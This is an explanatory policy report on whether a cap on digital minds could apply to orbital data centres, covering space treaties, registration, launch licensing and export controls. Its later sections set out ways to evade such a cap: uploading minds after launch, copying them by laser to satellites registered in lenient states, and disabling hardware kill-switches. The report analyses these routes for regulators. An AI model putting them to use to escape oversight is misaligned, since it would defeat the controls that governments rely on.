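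Solar panels explain little of the gap between Turyshev and Forethought. Forethought's version of a Starlink panel weighs about 18 kg per kilowatt, slightly more than Turyshev's. But Turyshev allows more weight for radiators, and his lower limit leaves only $150 per kilogram for building the satellite, after $100 per kilogram for launch. Forethought prices its Starlink-type panels at about $70 per kilogram, so a company that could build the rest of the satellite nearly as cheaply might meet even that limit, though a maker of conventional spacecraft probably couldn't.

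All these studies compare the cost of computing in orbit with the cost on the ground, but someone who wanted to run minds beyond a cap might pay more. Launching one two-tonne AI1 satellite would cost about $3 million at Forethought's current price, or $7 million at the Falcon 9 price that Turyshev uses. The computing hardware would cost about $3 million more at Forethought's rate. The spacecraft itself would add to the total, but a wealthy individual might be able to afford a satellite that could run several hundred minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s well before orbital data centres make commercial sense.

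### Sunlight in deep space

Sunlight spreads out as it travels, so its strength falls with the square of the distance from the Sun:

S = 1,361/d² watts per square metre

where d is the distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's distance. At Mars (d = 1.5) a panel receives about 590 W per square metre, at Jupiter (d = 5.2) about 50 W, and at Neptune (d = 30) only 1.5 W. Turyshev's 5.6 square kilometres of solar panels per gigawatt would grow to about 150 at Jupiter. An owner who went that far would probably want another source of power, such as a nuclear reactor.

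However, a computer in deep space, millions of kilometres from the Earth, would receive as much sunlight as a satellite in dawn-dusk orbit if it orbited the Sun at the Earth's distance. It would also lose heat a little more easily. Gaalema and colleagues calculate that their radiator would run at about 17°C at L5, a point on the Earth's orbit around the Sun far from the planet, compared with 24°C in an orbit 600 km above the Earth.

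The Sun's total output limits how many minds solar-powered hardware could run. Sunlight at the Earth's distance delivers 1,361 W per square metre, and multiplying that by the area of a sphere with the radius of the Earth's orbit gives about 3.8 × 10²⁶ W. *When to compute in space* (Thummala and Falco, 2025) notes that Google justifies its Suncatcher project partly on the ground that the Sun's output is more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity use. With today's chips, and ignoring all losses, that output would run 1.6 × 10²⁴ minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Even at 10²² FLOP/s each, it would run about 20 million emulations for every person now alive.

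No technology now in prospect could collect more than a minute fraction of the Sun's power. Collecting a billionth of it at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take about 280 million square kilometres of solar panels, more than half the surface area of the Earth.

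## Whose law governs a computer in space?

For the most part, a computer in space is governed by the law of the country that registered it. A satellite is outside every country's territory, but the 1967 Outer Space Treaty keeps each registered satellite under one country's jurisdiction and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. A population cap could therefore apply to an orbiting computer if the country that registered it had adopted one. If that country had no cap, no existing treaty would limit the number of minds on board.

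### What the Outer Space Treaty provides

The Outer Space Treaty, whose long official title begins *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, took effect in October 1967. It had 116 parties at the start of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025).

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to appropriate any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. So a government can't declare a band of orbits its territory and apply its cap to everyone who passes through. Article I leaves space free for all states to use, so a state's cap gives it no right to stop another state's satellite for running too many minds.

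Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Companies need authorisation and "continuing supervision" from "the appropriate State Party", a term the treaty does not define. A state with a cap on digital minds could write it into every licence, and its duty to supervise the company would continue after launch.

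Under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state may have to pay for damage that a space object causes if the state launched the object, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it. Lawyers call such a state a launching state. Under Article VIII, the state that has the object on its register keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it and any personnel while it is in space.

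If the United States registers SpaceX's Starmind satellites, as seems likely, Congress could apply a cap to them. A European cap would not apply to them through Article VIII, and neither cap would apply to China's Three-Body satellites if China registers those.

The Outer Space Treaty has no rule about what anyone may compute. Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and Article IX requires states to consult each other before an activity that might interfere with other states' activities in space. Running a million minds would not fall under either article. But Article III requires states to follow international law in space, so a future treaty that capped digital minds could apply in orbit to the states that joined it.

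The additions that Bostrom and Shulman want to the Outer Space Treaty would also bind only the countries that accept them, and under Article XV they would take effect only once a majority of the parties had done so. The United States seems unlikely to accept them. According to an automatic transcript (the United Nations' *Outer Space*), a speaker who appears to have been the American delegate told a UN legal subcommittee in April 2026 that the current framework was effective and needed no further binding agreements.

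### Liability and registration

Two later agreements, printed with the treaty in United Nations (2002), add details. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage its object does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. For damage to another state's satellite, it must pay only if the state or people it is responsible for were at fault. When several states took part in a launch, the victim can claim the full sum from any of them.

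"Damage" here means death, injury, other harm to health, or the loss or destruction of property. Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026) point out in *In orbit* that the convention does not address purely economic losses. If digital lawyers on another country's satellites took the jobs of a million human lawyers, as in Hanson's account of cheap copies, the human lawyers' government would have no claim under the convention.

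The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, had 76 parties at the start of 2025. It requires a launching state to enter each space object in a national register. If an object has several launching states, they choose one to register it. That state must also give the UN the object's orbit, date and place of launch, and "general function". It does not have to report who owns the object or how much computing power it carries.

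States can also describe a space object's function very loosely. In the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2020), the United States lists both satellites and cargo ships as engaged in "practical applications and uses of space technology such as weather or communications". A state could presumably describe a satellite running 500 digital minds the same way.

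### Asgardia-1

One group has already tried to use a satellite to found a nation with its own laws. In October 2016 the Russian businessman Igor Ashurbeyli announced Asgardia, a "space nation" that anybody could join online. Its first satellite, Asgardia-1, carried a 512-gigabyte drive to test long-term data storage in orbit. VICE's *The First Space-Based ‘Nation’ Wants to Store Data Off-Planet, Beyond the Law* raised the possibility that Asgardia could lead to a data haven or tax haven, because its draft constitution promised bank secrecy and "the immunity of commercial secrets".

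HavenCo was a precedent at sea. The company spent eight years storing data on Sealand, a wartime platform off the English coast whose occupants had declared it a sovereign principality. HavenCo went offline in 2008 after legal and financial trouble.

Asgardia-1 remained under American law throughout. It flew from Virginia on an American rocket in November 2017, and the United States registered it under the stock description quoted above. Before the launch, some of Asgardia's members had uploaded pirated music and videos to the database meant for the satellite. In VICE's *Citizens of Space 'Nation' Asgardia Are Already Violating Earthly Laws*, the space law scholar Michael Dodge explained that storing the files in orbit would offer little protection from copyright law. He said the FCC would have some say over what the satellite transmitted, and the Federal Aviation Administration could withdraw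 the rocket's launch licence. Under its terms of use, Asgardia could already shut out anyone who broke American, Austrian or British copyright law.

Ashurbeyli nonetheless told reporters at the launch that the satellite "represents a new territory" (ROOM, 2017). The Conversation explained that international lawyers would disagree because nobody lived on Asgardia-1, and Asgardia's government did not control its supposed citizens and had no capacity to deal with other states.

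The satellite weighed 2.21 kg and had no engine. Miller and Dailey (2017) give its planned mission length as two years in *Asgardia-1 Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)*. It re-entered the atmosphere on 12 September 2022, according to Nanosats.eu's *Asgardia-1*, whose compilers could find no mention of it after 2018. Three days before re-entry, Asgardia held a referendum on amending its constitution to make the birth of the first human child in space its new main mission (ROOM (2023)).

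If a computer running digital minds had been launched the same way, it would have been in the same legal position, and an American cap could have applied to it.

### Lenient states

Asgardia might have had more freedom if it had launched from a country outside the space treaties. Mark Sundahl, a professor of space law, told VICE that such a launch would carry no obligations under international law: "At that point, it's the Wild West." That is probably an overstatement, because customary law binds states whether or not they sign a treaty. According to *The New Space Age*, this includes the rule that a launching state must register its object. Customary law does not limit digital minds, however.

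A country that is outside the Outer Space Treaty and able to launch a data centre might be hard to find. According to VICE, every country that had reached orbit by 2017 had signed the treaty, and a newcomer would face heavy pressure to do the same. The Secure World Foundation (2025) counted eighteen states that sit on the UN's space committee without being parties, but committee membership does not mean a state can launch anything. A party could also leave with a year's notice under Article XVI. Staying out of the treaty would bring the owner of a data centre little benefit, though, because the treaty does not limit computation.

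Finding a state that belongs to the treaty and has no cap would be simpler. Shipping companies have long registered vessels in countries with low fees and light rules, a practice known as using a flag of convenience. *Towards 'Flags of Convenience' in Space?* (von der Dunk, 2012) considered whether, as private activity grew, space companies would do the same. The Registration Convention lets each state set the conditions for its own register. In *Transfer of Ownership In-Orbit*, Liameti, Brouma and Anagnostopoulou (2021) thought that this unintentionally allows flags of convenience, but they did not yet see a real threat to the space industry.

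The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and the state whose flag it flies, but states have never agreed on what that means. Space law has no such rule, but liability provides a different safeguard. The state of registry is supposed to be a launching state, which remains liable for damage however long the satellite stays up. A small country that sold registrations could therefore have to pay for a crash on the other side of the world.

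That gives the country a good reason to be strict about safety but hardly any reason to be strict about minds. A satellite running a million copies is no more likely to cause damage by falling than one running ten, and the Liability Convention doesn't cover lost jobs or diluted votes. A country could require good engineering and full insurance without limiting what its customers ran. The Space Review describes a similar problem with patents. An inventor has to obtain protection in every country where a rival might register a satellite, and the rival can look for a country the inventor missed.

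### Sales and missing registrations

Owners can also sell satellites after launch. The treaties do not mention such sales, and governments have handled them inconsistently. When Hong Kong returned to China in 1997, Britain removed two AsiaSat satellites from its register and China added them to its own. China had been a launching state for both, so the transfer was fairly easy. A Swedish company's purchase of a British satellite in 1996 caused more confusion. Sweden had played no part in the launch but registered the satellite three years later as Sirius-1. Britain moved it to a supplementary register without telling the UN. Britain, not Sweden, reported the satellite's eventual move to a graveyard orbit.

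Liameti and colleagues illustrate the legal difficulty with an imaginary sale. A company in state B launches a satellite, and B registers it. Three years later, a company in state E, which had nothing to do with the launch, buys it. On the prevailing view, jurisdiction comes from registration, so B still has it. But B can no longer license the operator or revoke its licence. E can, but the satellite is not on its register. Liameti and colleagues argue that jurisdiction comes from ownership and effective control, and that registration is only evidence of it. When the Dutch company New Skies Satellites acquired four satellites in orbit, the Netherlands took a similar position, telling the UN that it had jurisdiction and control over them as the new owner's home state.

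Suppose that B has a cap and E does not. On the prevailing view, B's cap still applies to the satellite, but B cannot reach anyone to punish for breaking it. If Liameti and colleagues are right, B's cap may no longer apply after the sale. B could protect itself by requiring its approval for any sale to a foreign buyer, as long as the seller still had assets in B.

A 2007 UN resolution, 62/101, recommends that states report such changes, and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) offers a form with a section for them, according to its *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*. The problem remains unsettled, and in June 2026 Britain, Germany and Luxembourg helped organise a meeting in Vienna called "Satellite Transfers between States: What Works, What Doesn't, What's Next", listed in UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026).

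Some satellites have no state of registry. A French company launched Spot-7 on an Indian rocket in 2014 and soon handed it over to Azerbaijan, and no state registered it at the time. Neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the Registration Convention sets a penalty for failing to register a satellite. Without a register entry, Article VIII doesn't identify a state with jurisdiction, but Article VI still makes states responsible for what their companies do. The operator of an unregistered computer would therefore still answer to a government.

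### Machines built in space

The rules on liability and registration depend on a launch. If a robotic factory landed on an asteroid, refined its metal and silicon, and built a computer there, the computer itself would never have been launched. The Registration Convention covers objects "launched into Earth orbit or beyond", so on a literal reading nobody would have to register the computer. It would also have no launching state to pay for damage and no state of registry to exercise jurisdiction.

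Lawyers could close much of that gap by interpretation. Article VIII mentions objects "constructed on a celestial body", but only in a sentence about who owns them. Muzyka (2023), in *Space Products and Space-Made Products*, considers that things made in space from space resources have a legal status similar to that of ordinary space objects. The conventions also count component parts as space objects, so a computer with processors from Earth would contain launched parts. A launching state can be one whose "facility" launches an object, and the facility need not be on Earth. If one of Musk's proposed lunar factories launched AI satellites, the state responsible for the factory might qualify as a launching state.

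Article VI provides a firmer legal basis because it applies to activities, regardless of how the equipment came to be in space. If an American company ran the asteroid factory, the United States would have to authorise and supervise it. A government that wanted its cap to cover such machines would do better to regulate what its companies and citizens run anywhere than to rely on its register of satellites.

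The Moon Agreement of 1979, which also applies to asteroids, goes further. A state that sets up a station must tell the UN the station's location and purpose, then report every year whether it is still in use and whether its purpose has changed. Only 17 states had joined by 2025.

### Would a digital mind be "personnel"?

Article VIII gives the state of registry jurisdiction over a space object and its "personnel", a word the treaties do not define. The drafters presumably had human crews in mind, since Article V calls astronauts "envoys of mankind" and a 1968 agreement obliges states to rescue spacecraft personnel and send them home. The Moon Agreement counts "any person on the Moon" as part of a spacecraft's personnel, but whether that includes a digital mind depends on whether a digital mind is a person.

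One could argue that whether a mind counts as crew depends on the work it does. A mind that steered the satellite and managed its power would be doing a crew's job. A mind that only lived there, or drafted contracts for customers on Earth, would have a weaker claim. The answer might make little difference to a cap, because the state of registry has jurisdiction over the computer either way and could order its owner to switch off some of the copies.

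The legal status of digital minds would matter more after an accident. If one state's satellite destroyed another's with 500 minds aboard, the loss might count under the Liability Convention as damaged property or as 500 deaths. Their status could also affect who pays. JURIST's *The Lunar Jurisdictional Trap* warns that a state might escape liability for damage in space by arguing that an algorithm's unpredictable error is nobody's fault. That argument would be harder to make if the algorithm were legally a person, because the convention makes a state liable for the fault of "persons for whom it is responsible".

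Minds can also move without their hardware. A mind on an American satellite could send a copy of itself by laser to a satellite registered in a country with no cap. Nothing would be launched or sold, and neither country's register would change. Because Article VIII ties personnel to a particular space object, the copy would presumably come under the second country's jurisdiction as soon as it started running.

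### Does national law follow the data?

Lawyers are already arguing about whose law should govern ordinary data on orbiting computers. In Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), Joseph Yaffe proposes that data aboard a satellite should be subject only to the law of the satellite's state of registry. For data privacy and export control, an American satellite would count as American soil wherever it flew. Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data goes up or comes down. In return, operators would have to prove cryptographically that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

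Yaffe is an executive at Aetherflux, an orbital computing company that would benefit from a single set of rules. The proposal would help a country that wanted to cap minds on its own satellites, since it would confirm that jurisdiction over the hardware extends to the software. It would also make a register without a cap more valuable, because other governments would agree in advance to leave the data alone while it was in orbit.

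Giannoni-Crystal (2026), in *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*, identifies four ways the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could apply to a data centre in space. The operator might have an establishment in the EU, offer goods or services to people there, or monitor their behaviour. The regulation would also arguably cover a satellite that an EU country had registered, much as it covers ships. Only the last of these depends on registration, so the GDPR could also apply to satellites registered outside the EU. A country that wrote its cap on digital minds in the same way could apply it to any company that sold the minds' work to customers there, although the cap would miss minds that dealt only with each other.

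Applying the law to a foreign company is easier than enforcing it. Giannoni-Crystal quotes the EU's data protection board, which concedes that enforcing the law against a company with no property in the EU seems very difficult, "if not impossible". In 2025 Italy's regulator ordered the Chinese chatbot service DeepSeek to suspend its processing. The app disappeared from app stores, but Italians could still open the website. *On-Orbit Data Processing*, an article in the journal *Air and Space Law*, concludes that privacy rules may apply in orbit but that enforcement problems limit their effect.

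Some commentators go further and call this a legal vacuum. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) predicts "Legal Ghost Ships", powerful computers that no audit or subpoena can reach. It argues that no court on the ground can seize an orbiting server, and that the launching state has no treaty obligation to enforce another country's privacy law. National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) describes a "governance vacuum", partly because auditors can't visit the hardware.

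Lupi and de Sá e Frade reply that orbital data centres operate in a physical vacuum but "not in a regulatory vacuum". The law of the state of registry applies first, and rules on data protection, cybersecurity and AI may also apply. The JURIST article accepts that the United States would keep jurisdiction and control over SpaceX's satellites, so an American court could order SpaceX to hand over data or shut down a program. The complaint about a vacuum is much stronger from a country that did not register the satellite. India or France might have a clear law, or a cap on running digital minds, and still depend on the United States to enforce it.

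### Operators on Earth

A government has jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies, even when another country registers their satellites. Australia said in a reply published by the United Nations that its Space Activities Act of 1998 regulated space activities by Australian nationals outside Australia as well as launches from its soil. The UK Space Agency's *UK Registry of Space Objects* (2021) describes cases in which Britain has licensed an operator even though another state would register the satellite. A cap on running digital minds could work the same way. If a British company put its minds on a satellite registered in a lenient country, a British court could still fine the company or jail its directors.

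National Law Review proposes, as a general rule, that an orbital data centre be governed mainly by the law of the country where its operator is incorporated and does most of its business. This would prevent a company from escaping a cap just by changing a satellite's registration. The company could still move its headquarters, which is more expensive but does happen.

A country that lost an operator in this way could still refuse to trade with it. Article 27 of the proposed EU Space Act, as Lupi and de Sá e Frade describe the draft, would let companies supply certain space-based data in the EU only if it came from satellites on the Union's register. A state with a cap could similarly ban imports of work done by digital minds on satellites that did not comply with the cap. The ban would work best if the state had a large market where the satellite's owner wanted to sell.

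Giannoni-Crystal expects that, for the near future, every operator will have ground stations, assets or customers in some country, which regulators can use as leverage. She warns that this could change if links between satellites make operators less dependent on the ground. An owner who wanted to run minds for their own sake, with no customers to serve, could cut those ties sooner than a business. The state of registry would still have jurisdiction over the satellite, but it would need a way to enforce its law on the computer.

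## Could launch licensing keep computing hardware under Earth's rules?

Launch licensing could probably restrain a large fleet of orbiting computers, but it would be much less effective against a few satellites. No licence now limits how many digital minds a satellite may run. American officials review almost every private payload that flies on an American rocket for dangers to safety, security and foreign policy, but they have no general mandate to ask what programs a computer will run in orbit.

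### An American satellite on its way to orbit

To launch a data-centre satellite from Florida, a rocket operator needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees commercial launches from American soil and launches by American citizens anywhere, according to a notice by the FAA (2024). An American launch company therefore can't avoid the FAA by moving its rockets abroad, but a satellite owner can hire a foreign launch company.

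The FAA first reviews the launch, which it approves unless it finds a threat to national security, foreign policy or the country's international obligations (CustomsMobile, *Policy review and approval*). It then reviews the payload, meaning what the rocket will carry. The eCFR's *Payload review and determination* requires the applicant to give the satellite's function, size, weight, composition and orbit, and to name its owner, operator and any foreign owners. The applicant must also explain what the satellite will do during its lifetime and disclose any encryption of its stored data or transmissions. The FAA consults the Defense and State Departments, and it can refuse a payload on the same policy grounds as a launch, or if the payload would endanger public health, safety or property.

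A government that wanted to know about digital minds could start with this form, since applicants already have to describe the satellite's function and planned operations. But the FAA could not refuse a satellite just because the minds on board would lead miserable lives, or because too many minds were already running. Officials could try to argue that a large population of fast minds threatened national security, but they would have a stronger case if the United States had joined a treaty that capped running copies. A launch that broke the cap would then jeopardise the country's international obligations, and the FAA could arguably refuse it under the existing rule.

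The payload review doesn't cover satellites that the US government owns or operates, so it would not restrict a military data centre. It also takes place before launch and relies on the applicant's description. Once the rocket has released the satellite, the FAA has little authority over it.

The company also needs a radio licence from the FCC, which lasts for years. The FCC can attach conditions to the licence and punish the operator for breaking them. But its authority over satellites comes from their use of radio, and orbital data centres may need very little of it. The Starmind satellites will communicate mainly by laser, and SpaceX may use its two radio bands only for backup and emergency control, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. If those transmissions cause harmful interference, SpaceX must stop them at once, but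 the lasers and computers would keep running.

A satellite that communicated only by laser would presumably need no FCC licence. Its owner would be taking a considerable risk, because a satellite that loses its aim may need radio to recover. Someone trying to avoid regulators might accept that risk, but a company with a million satellites probably wouldn't.

In the last step, the FCC sends details of the satellite's frequencies to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio between countries. The ITU checks the filing against its rules and publishes it so that other countries can raise concerns about interference. It does not review what the satellite computes, and its rules stop at 3,000 gigahertz, so they don't cover a typical communications laser, which operates at roughly 190,000 gigahertz. Countries without much of a space industry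 can also file. In 2021, Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites linked to the startup E-Space. The ITU's deadlines, which are meant to stop countries from hoarding frequencies, follow the same timetable as those in Starmind's licence.

### The missing licence for orbital computing

The Starmind case shows how narrowly the FCC reads its powers. Astronomers and environmental groups wanted it to consider light pollution, rocket exhaust and the effects of satellites burning up in the atmosphere. According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, the FCC replied that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society had urged the FCC to consider astronomy because no other licensing agency could. The FCC would probably also say that counting digital minds is outside its jurisdiction.

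SpaceX argued that the main federal law on environmental review does not apply to operations solely in space, and that the FAA and other agencies already review the launches. The FCC proposed in 2025 to exempt space operations from that law as "extraterritorial activities", according to Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026). In July 2026, DarkSky International, Environment America and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility asked the FCC for a single review of all the proposed orbital data centres in their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026). Four months later, the FCC approved Starmind without an environmental review.

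Congress could still extend a law to satellites on the American register, but if a statute doesn't mention space, companies can argue, as SpaceX did, that it doesn't apply there. A cap on running digital minds would therefore need to state that it applies in orbit.

No American agency clearly licenses orbital computing itself. Congress has given authority over private satellites that photograph the Earth to the Commerce Department, over launch and re-entry to the Transportation Department (which includes the FAA), and over radio to the FCC. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) places orbital computing outside all three areas, along with satellite repair and manufacturing in space. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Space-based Data Centers*, an article on a technology trade association's website, describes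 a general assumption that rules for a business on the ground also apply to its equivalent in orbit, but adds that many of those rules are impractical to enforce there.

Politicians have tried to fill this gap for more than a decade. A 2015 law required the Obama administration to propose a regulator for new kinds of space activity, and the administration chose the Transportation Department. Republicans in Congress preferred the Commerce Department and nearly passed a bill in 2018 to give it the role. The Biden administration sent Congress its own plan in 2023, just as a House committee was about to take up a very different bill, and both stalled. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) recounts this history and reports that the Trump administration is now going ahead without Congress.

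In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry*, which told the Commerce Department to design a way to authorise these activities. Under the resulting Space Commerce Certification, a company may apply for a certificate, and the department must normally decide within 120 days, with a presumption of approval. It can refuse only if the company is unlikely to keep its commitments or if the mission threatens national security, foreign relations and treaty obligations, or safety. After that, supervision may consist of little more than periodic statements from the company that it is complying.

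An agency that wanted to add a limit on digital minds to a certificate would have to show that the risk was "specific and compelling", that the condition would reduce it, and that the government had no less restrictive way to do so. That would be hard while nobody can establish that any system is a digital mind. The scheme is also voluntary, so a company that meant to break a cap could choose not to apply for one of these certificates, though it would still need FAA and FCC approvals.

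The Space Commerce Certification is at an early stage. The Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification* reports that the office chose four companies for a pilot in November 2026 and published a draft application form. Greenberg Traurig's *Office of Space Commerce Launches Mission Authorization Pilot Program* describes the pilot as non-binding. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *Cleared for Launch* say the scheme appears to bypass the law on how agencies make rules. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that it may add to the uncertainty it is supposed to reduce.

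Firmer licensing rules would probably have to come from Congress. The Disruptive Competition Project notes that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision made it harder for agencies to regulate without explicit instructions from Congress, and that leaders of the House science committee have already questioned the FCC's authority over space safety. It wants Congress to put one regulator in charge of new space activities, prevent flags of convenience, and require operators to follow the rules that apply on the ground where practicable.

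Government policy is moving towards faster launch approvals. A second executive order, *Ensuring American Space Superiority*, followed in December 2025. According to Forethought, the two orders direct agencies to speed up or eliminate environmental reviews for launch licences. Neither order stops Congress from passing a cap, but launch regulators are now under instructions to remove obstacles, and asking applicants about digital minds would look like adding one.

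### China and New Zealand

China also licenses private launches. Under measures it adopted in 2002, a company must apply at least nine months before launch and show that the project will not endanger national security, harm the national interest or conflict with China's foreign policy and treaty commitments. "National interest" is a broad ground for refusal, and Chinese officials could probably use it to block a satellite built to run digital minds without a new law. But they might not want to, because Zhejiang Lab has government backing, which gives the state an interest in the success of the lab's Three-Body constellation.

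New Zealand, where the American company Rocket Lab launches small rockets, offers a more useful model for a cap. Its government requires a permit for each payload and announced in 2019 that it would refuse some because of their intended use, including those meant to interfere with other spacecraft and those likely to cause serious or irreversible harm to the environment. A country could fairly easily add "running digital minds beyond the legal limit" to its own list of refused uses, but the rule would still depend on applicants describing the intended use honestly.

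### Export controls on chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but its export regulations do not count a launch into space as an export. An American company can launch Nvidia processors from Florida without an export licence. Sending the same processors to a foreign launch site is an export, even if they stay there only a few weeks, and may require a licence depending on the chip and the country. In practice, American rules have kept American satellites and their parts off Chinese rockets for more than two decades.

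The regulations also cover some transactions in orbit. If an American owner transfers ownership or control of a satellite to a buyer in China, the transfer counts as an export even though the hardware hasn't moved. But renting a foreign customer remote access to the satellite's processors has generally not counted as exporting the chips.

Export controls would be most useful for enforcing a population cap against a lenient country that had rockets but no advanced chip industry. The United States could refuse to send chips there for launch, or allow it only if the satellite's owner accepted the cap. The controls would be much less useful against China, which can launch its own processors. They also restrict only who gets a chip and don't limit how many minds a permitted owner may run on it.

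### Launch as a chokepoint

The best argument for relying on launch licensing is that launches are hard to hide and hard to do cheaply. Orbital rockets leave from a small number of known sites, and early-warning satellites can detect their exhaust. Only Starship looks likely to make large orbital data centres affordable soon. Forethought puts its nearest competitors several years behind. China's Long March 9, designed to carry 150 tonnes to low orbit, is not expected before 2030 to 2033, and Europe, Japan and India have no comparable programme. Blue Origin's New Glenn already flies but carries 45 tonnes. A larger version, perhaps available from 2027, might carry more than 70 tonnes, but Blue Origin has shelved its work on reusing the upper stage, which Forethought considers essential to matching Starship's price.

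American regulators also limit how often Starship can fly. Forethought wrote in May 2026 that approvals for Starship's launch sites allowed 145 launches a year, and Canales gave about the same number on 1 December. In May 2025 the FAA raised the limit at Starbase, SpaceX's site in Texas, from five a year to 25, as Space.com reported in *SpaceX gets FAA approval for 25 Starship launches per year*. The FAA's review of Launch Complex 39A at the Kennedy Space Center allows another 44, and a second Florida site, SLC-37, accounts for the rest. NASASpaceflight's *FAA advances approval for up to 44 Starship launches from 39A* (2026) gives a total of 146.

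These limits come from environmental reviews, which are separate from launch licences. The FAA's *Record of Decision for SpaceX Starship-Super Heavy Launch Vehicle* is a final environmental decision that supports a licence for Starship at 39A, but SpaceX still needs the licence itself. The FAA considered noise, wildlife and air traffic when it set the limits, and it could raise them without considering computing.

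Forethought estimates that 145 launches could carry about half a gigawatt of computing a year. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per mind, that is enough for roughly two million more minds every year, or about 14,000 per launch. So even the present limit would not keep the number of minds low, but it would stop SpaceX from reaching the scale it wants. Forethought thinks the limit would have to rise at least 35-fold, to about 5,000 launches a year, before orbital data centres could become a substantial share of all computing. It expects regulators probably won't block this, although such a large increase could provoke political opposition, and a later administration might be stricter.

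A regulator would have the most power over a company with a large fleet, because satellites wear out and the company would need frequent launches to replace them. If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year to keep a million in service. At about 70 satellites per Starship, that would take nearly 3,000 launches a year. A government that discovered a breach of its cap could refuse further launches, and the fleet would slowly shrink without anyone having to reach a satellite in orbit.

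Concentrating launch capacity in one company also has a drawback. SpaceX builds the rockets, has run its own AI laboratory since merging with xAI, and will own the largest fleet of orbital computers if its plans succeed. A regulator could ask an independent launch company to check its customers' payloads and report anything suspicious, but SpaceX would often be checking its own payloads.

### Ways round a launch licence

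The biggest weakness of launch licensing is that it covers hardware, while minds can be uploaded after launch. An operator could truthfully tell the FAA that a satellite will provide general computing services, launch it with no minds on board and upload them the following week. To protect an AI model's weights from theft before launch, Forethought suggests launching satellites "empty" and sending the weights up over an encrypted link. Reviewers who checked such a payload for minds would find none.

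The ground link in Turyshev's example averages 26 gigabits per second. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would upload to the satellite in about five minutes, and a one-petabyte brain emulation would take three and a half days. The satellite could then make as many copies of the mind as its memory could hold, and send copies to other satellites by laser, without further contact with the ground.

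Small satellites would also weaken the chokepoint. Starship's advantage is that it can launch enormous quantities of hardware at a low price, and a wealthy owner who wanted only one computer in orbit wouldn't need it. Starcloud-1 weighs 60 kg, and its single H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, probably enough for one mind at human speed by Carlsmith's estimate. The AI1 satellite could run about 500 such minds. It weighs two tonnes, light enough for many rockets already in service, and a New Glenn could lift about 20 AI1 satellites, going by weight alone.

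Foreign launches are a more serious problem for a cap adopted by one country. If the United States refused a payload but China, India or a European state accepted it, the hardware would still reach space. Foreign competition has already weakened an American restriction on satellite photography. From 1997, American companies could not sell images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign companies. Foreign companies gradually offered sharper images, and in 2020 the United States relaxed its limit from two metres to 40 centimetres. A cap on digital minds that only some launching states enforced would come under similar pressure, especially if those states' companies were losing business. Eventually, factories in space could remove the need to launch finished computers.

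### What a licence condition would have to say

A usable condition would have to cover computation after launch. It might bar the operator from using the satellite to run digital minds beyond a stated total of operations per second, whoever owns the minds and wherever they came from. If the cap was meant to protect elections or welfare budgets, the condition would also need to limit the number of copies, because an owner can run more minds within the same total by slowing them down.

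The condition would also need a legal definition of a digital mind and a procedure for disputed cases, unless the government limited all computing on the satellite.

Existing licences and certificates deal mostly with changes to the spacecraft, its owner or its mission. A cap would also require the operator to report changes in software, including new minds received from the ground or another satellite. It would have to forbid sending copies to satellites outside the cap, because otherwise a licensed satellite could serve as a relay for an unlicensed fleet. The same obligations would have to bind anyone who bought the satellite or rented its processors.

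To enforce all this, a regulator would need reliable evidence of what the processors were doing and a way to make the operator comply. Fines and the threat of refusing future launches would work against a company that wanted to stay in business. From other operators, the government could demand a large bond before launch and keep the money if the operator broke the condition. Canales notes that the FCC required no bond from SpaceX for Starmind.

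The government could also require a control inside the hardware, such as processors that stop working unless they receive a signed renewal from the regulator every month. The owner could not easily replace the chips in orbit, so this would work even if the company dissolved or its directors fled. But the control would have to withstand years of attempts to disable it through software, and someone would have to confirm that it was installed. The last convenient time to check is before the satellite is loaded into the rocket, while an inspector can still open it. The FAA's payload rule requires a written description of the satellite but does not provide for such an inspection.

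## How often do satellites fly without permission or registration?

As far as anyone knows, satellites very rarely fly after a government has refused them permission. Missing paperwork is much more common. In February 2026, about 15% of the satellites and other spacecraft ever launched were absent from the UN register, mostly because of neglect, delay and confusion. Independent observers have still worked out who owned most of them.

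### Swarm Technologies

In 2017 Swarm Technologies, a Californian startup, asked the FCC to authorise four experimental satellites called SpaceBees. The company wanted to build a network of 100 tiny satellites to relay data from sensors and other devices on the ground. Each SpaceBee was about a quarter the size of a standard CubeSat, which is a cube 10 cm across.

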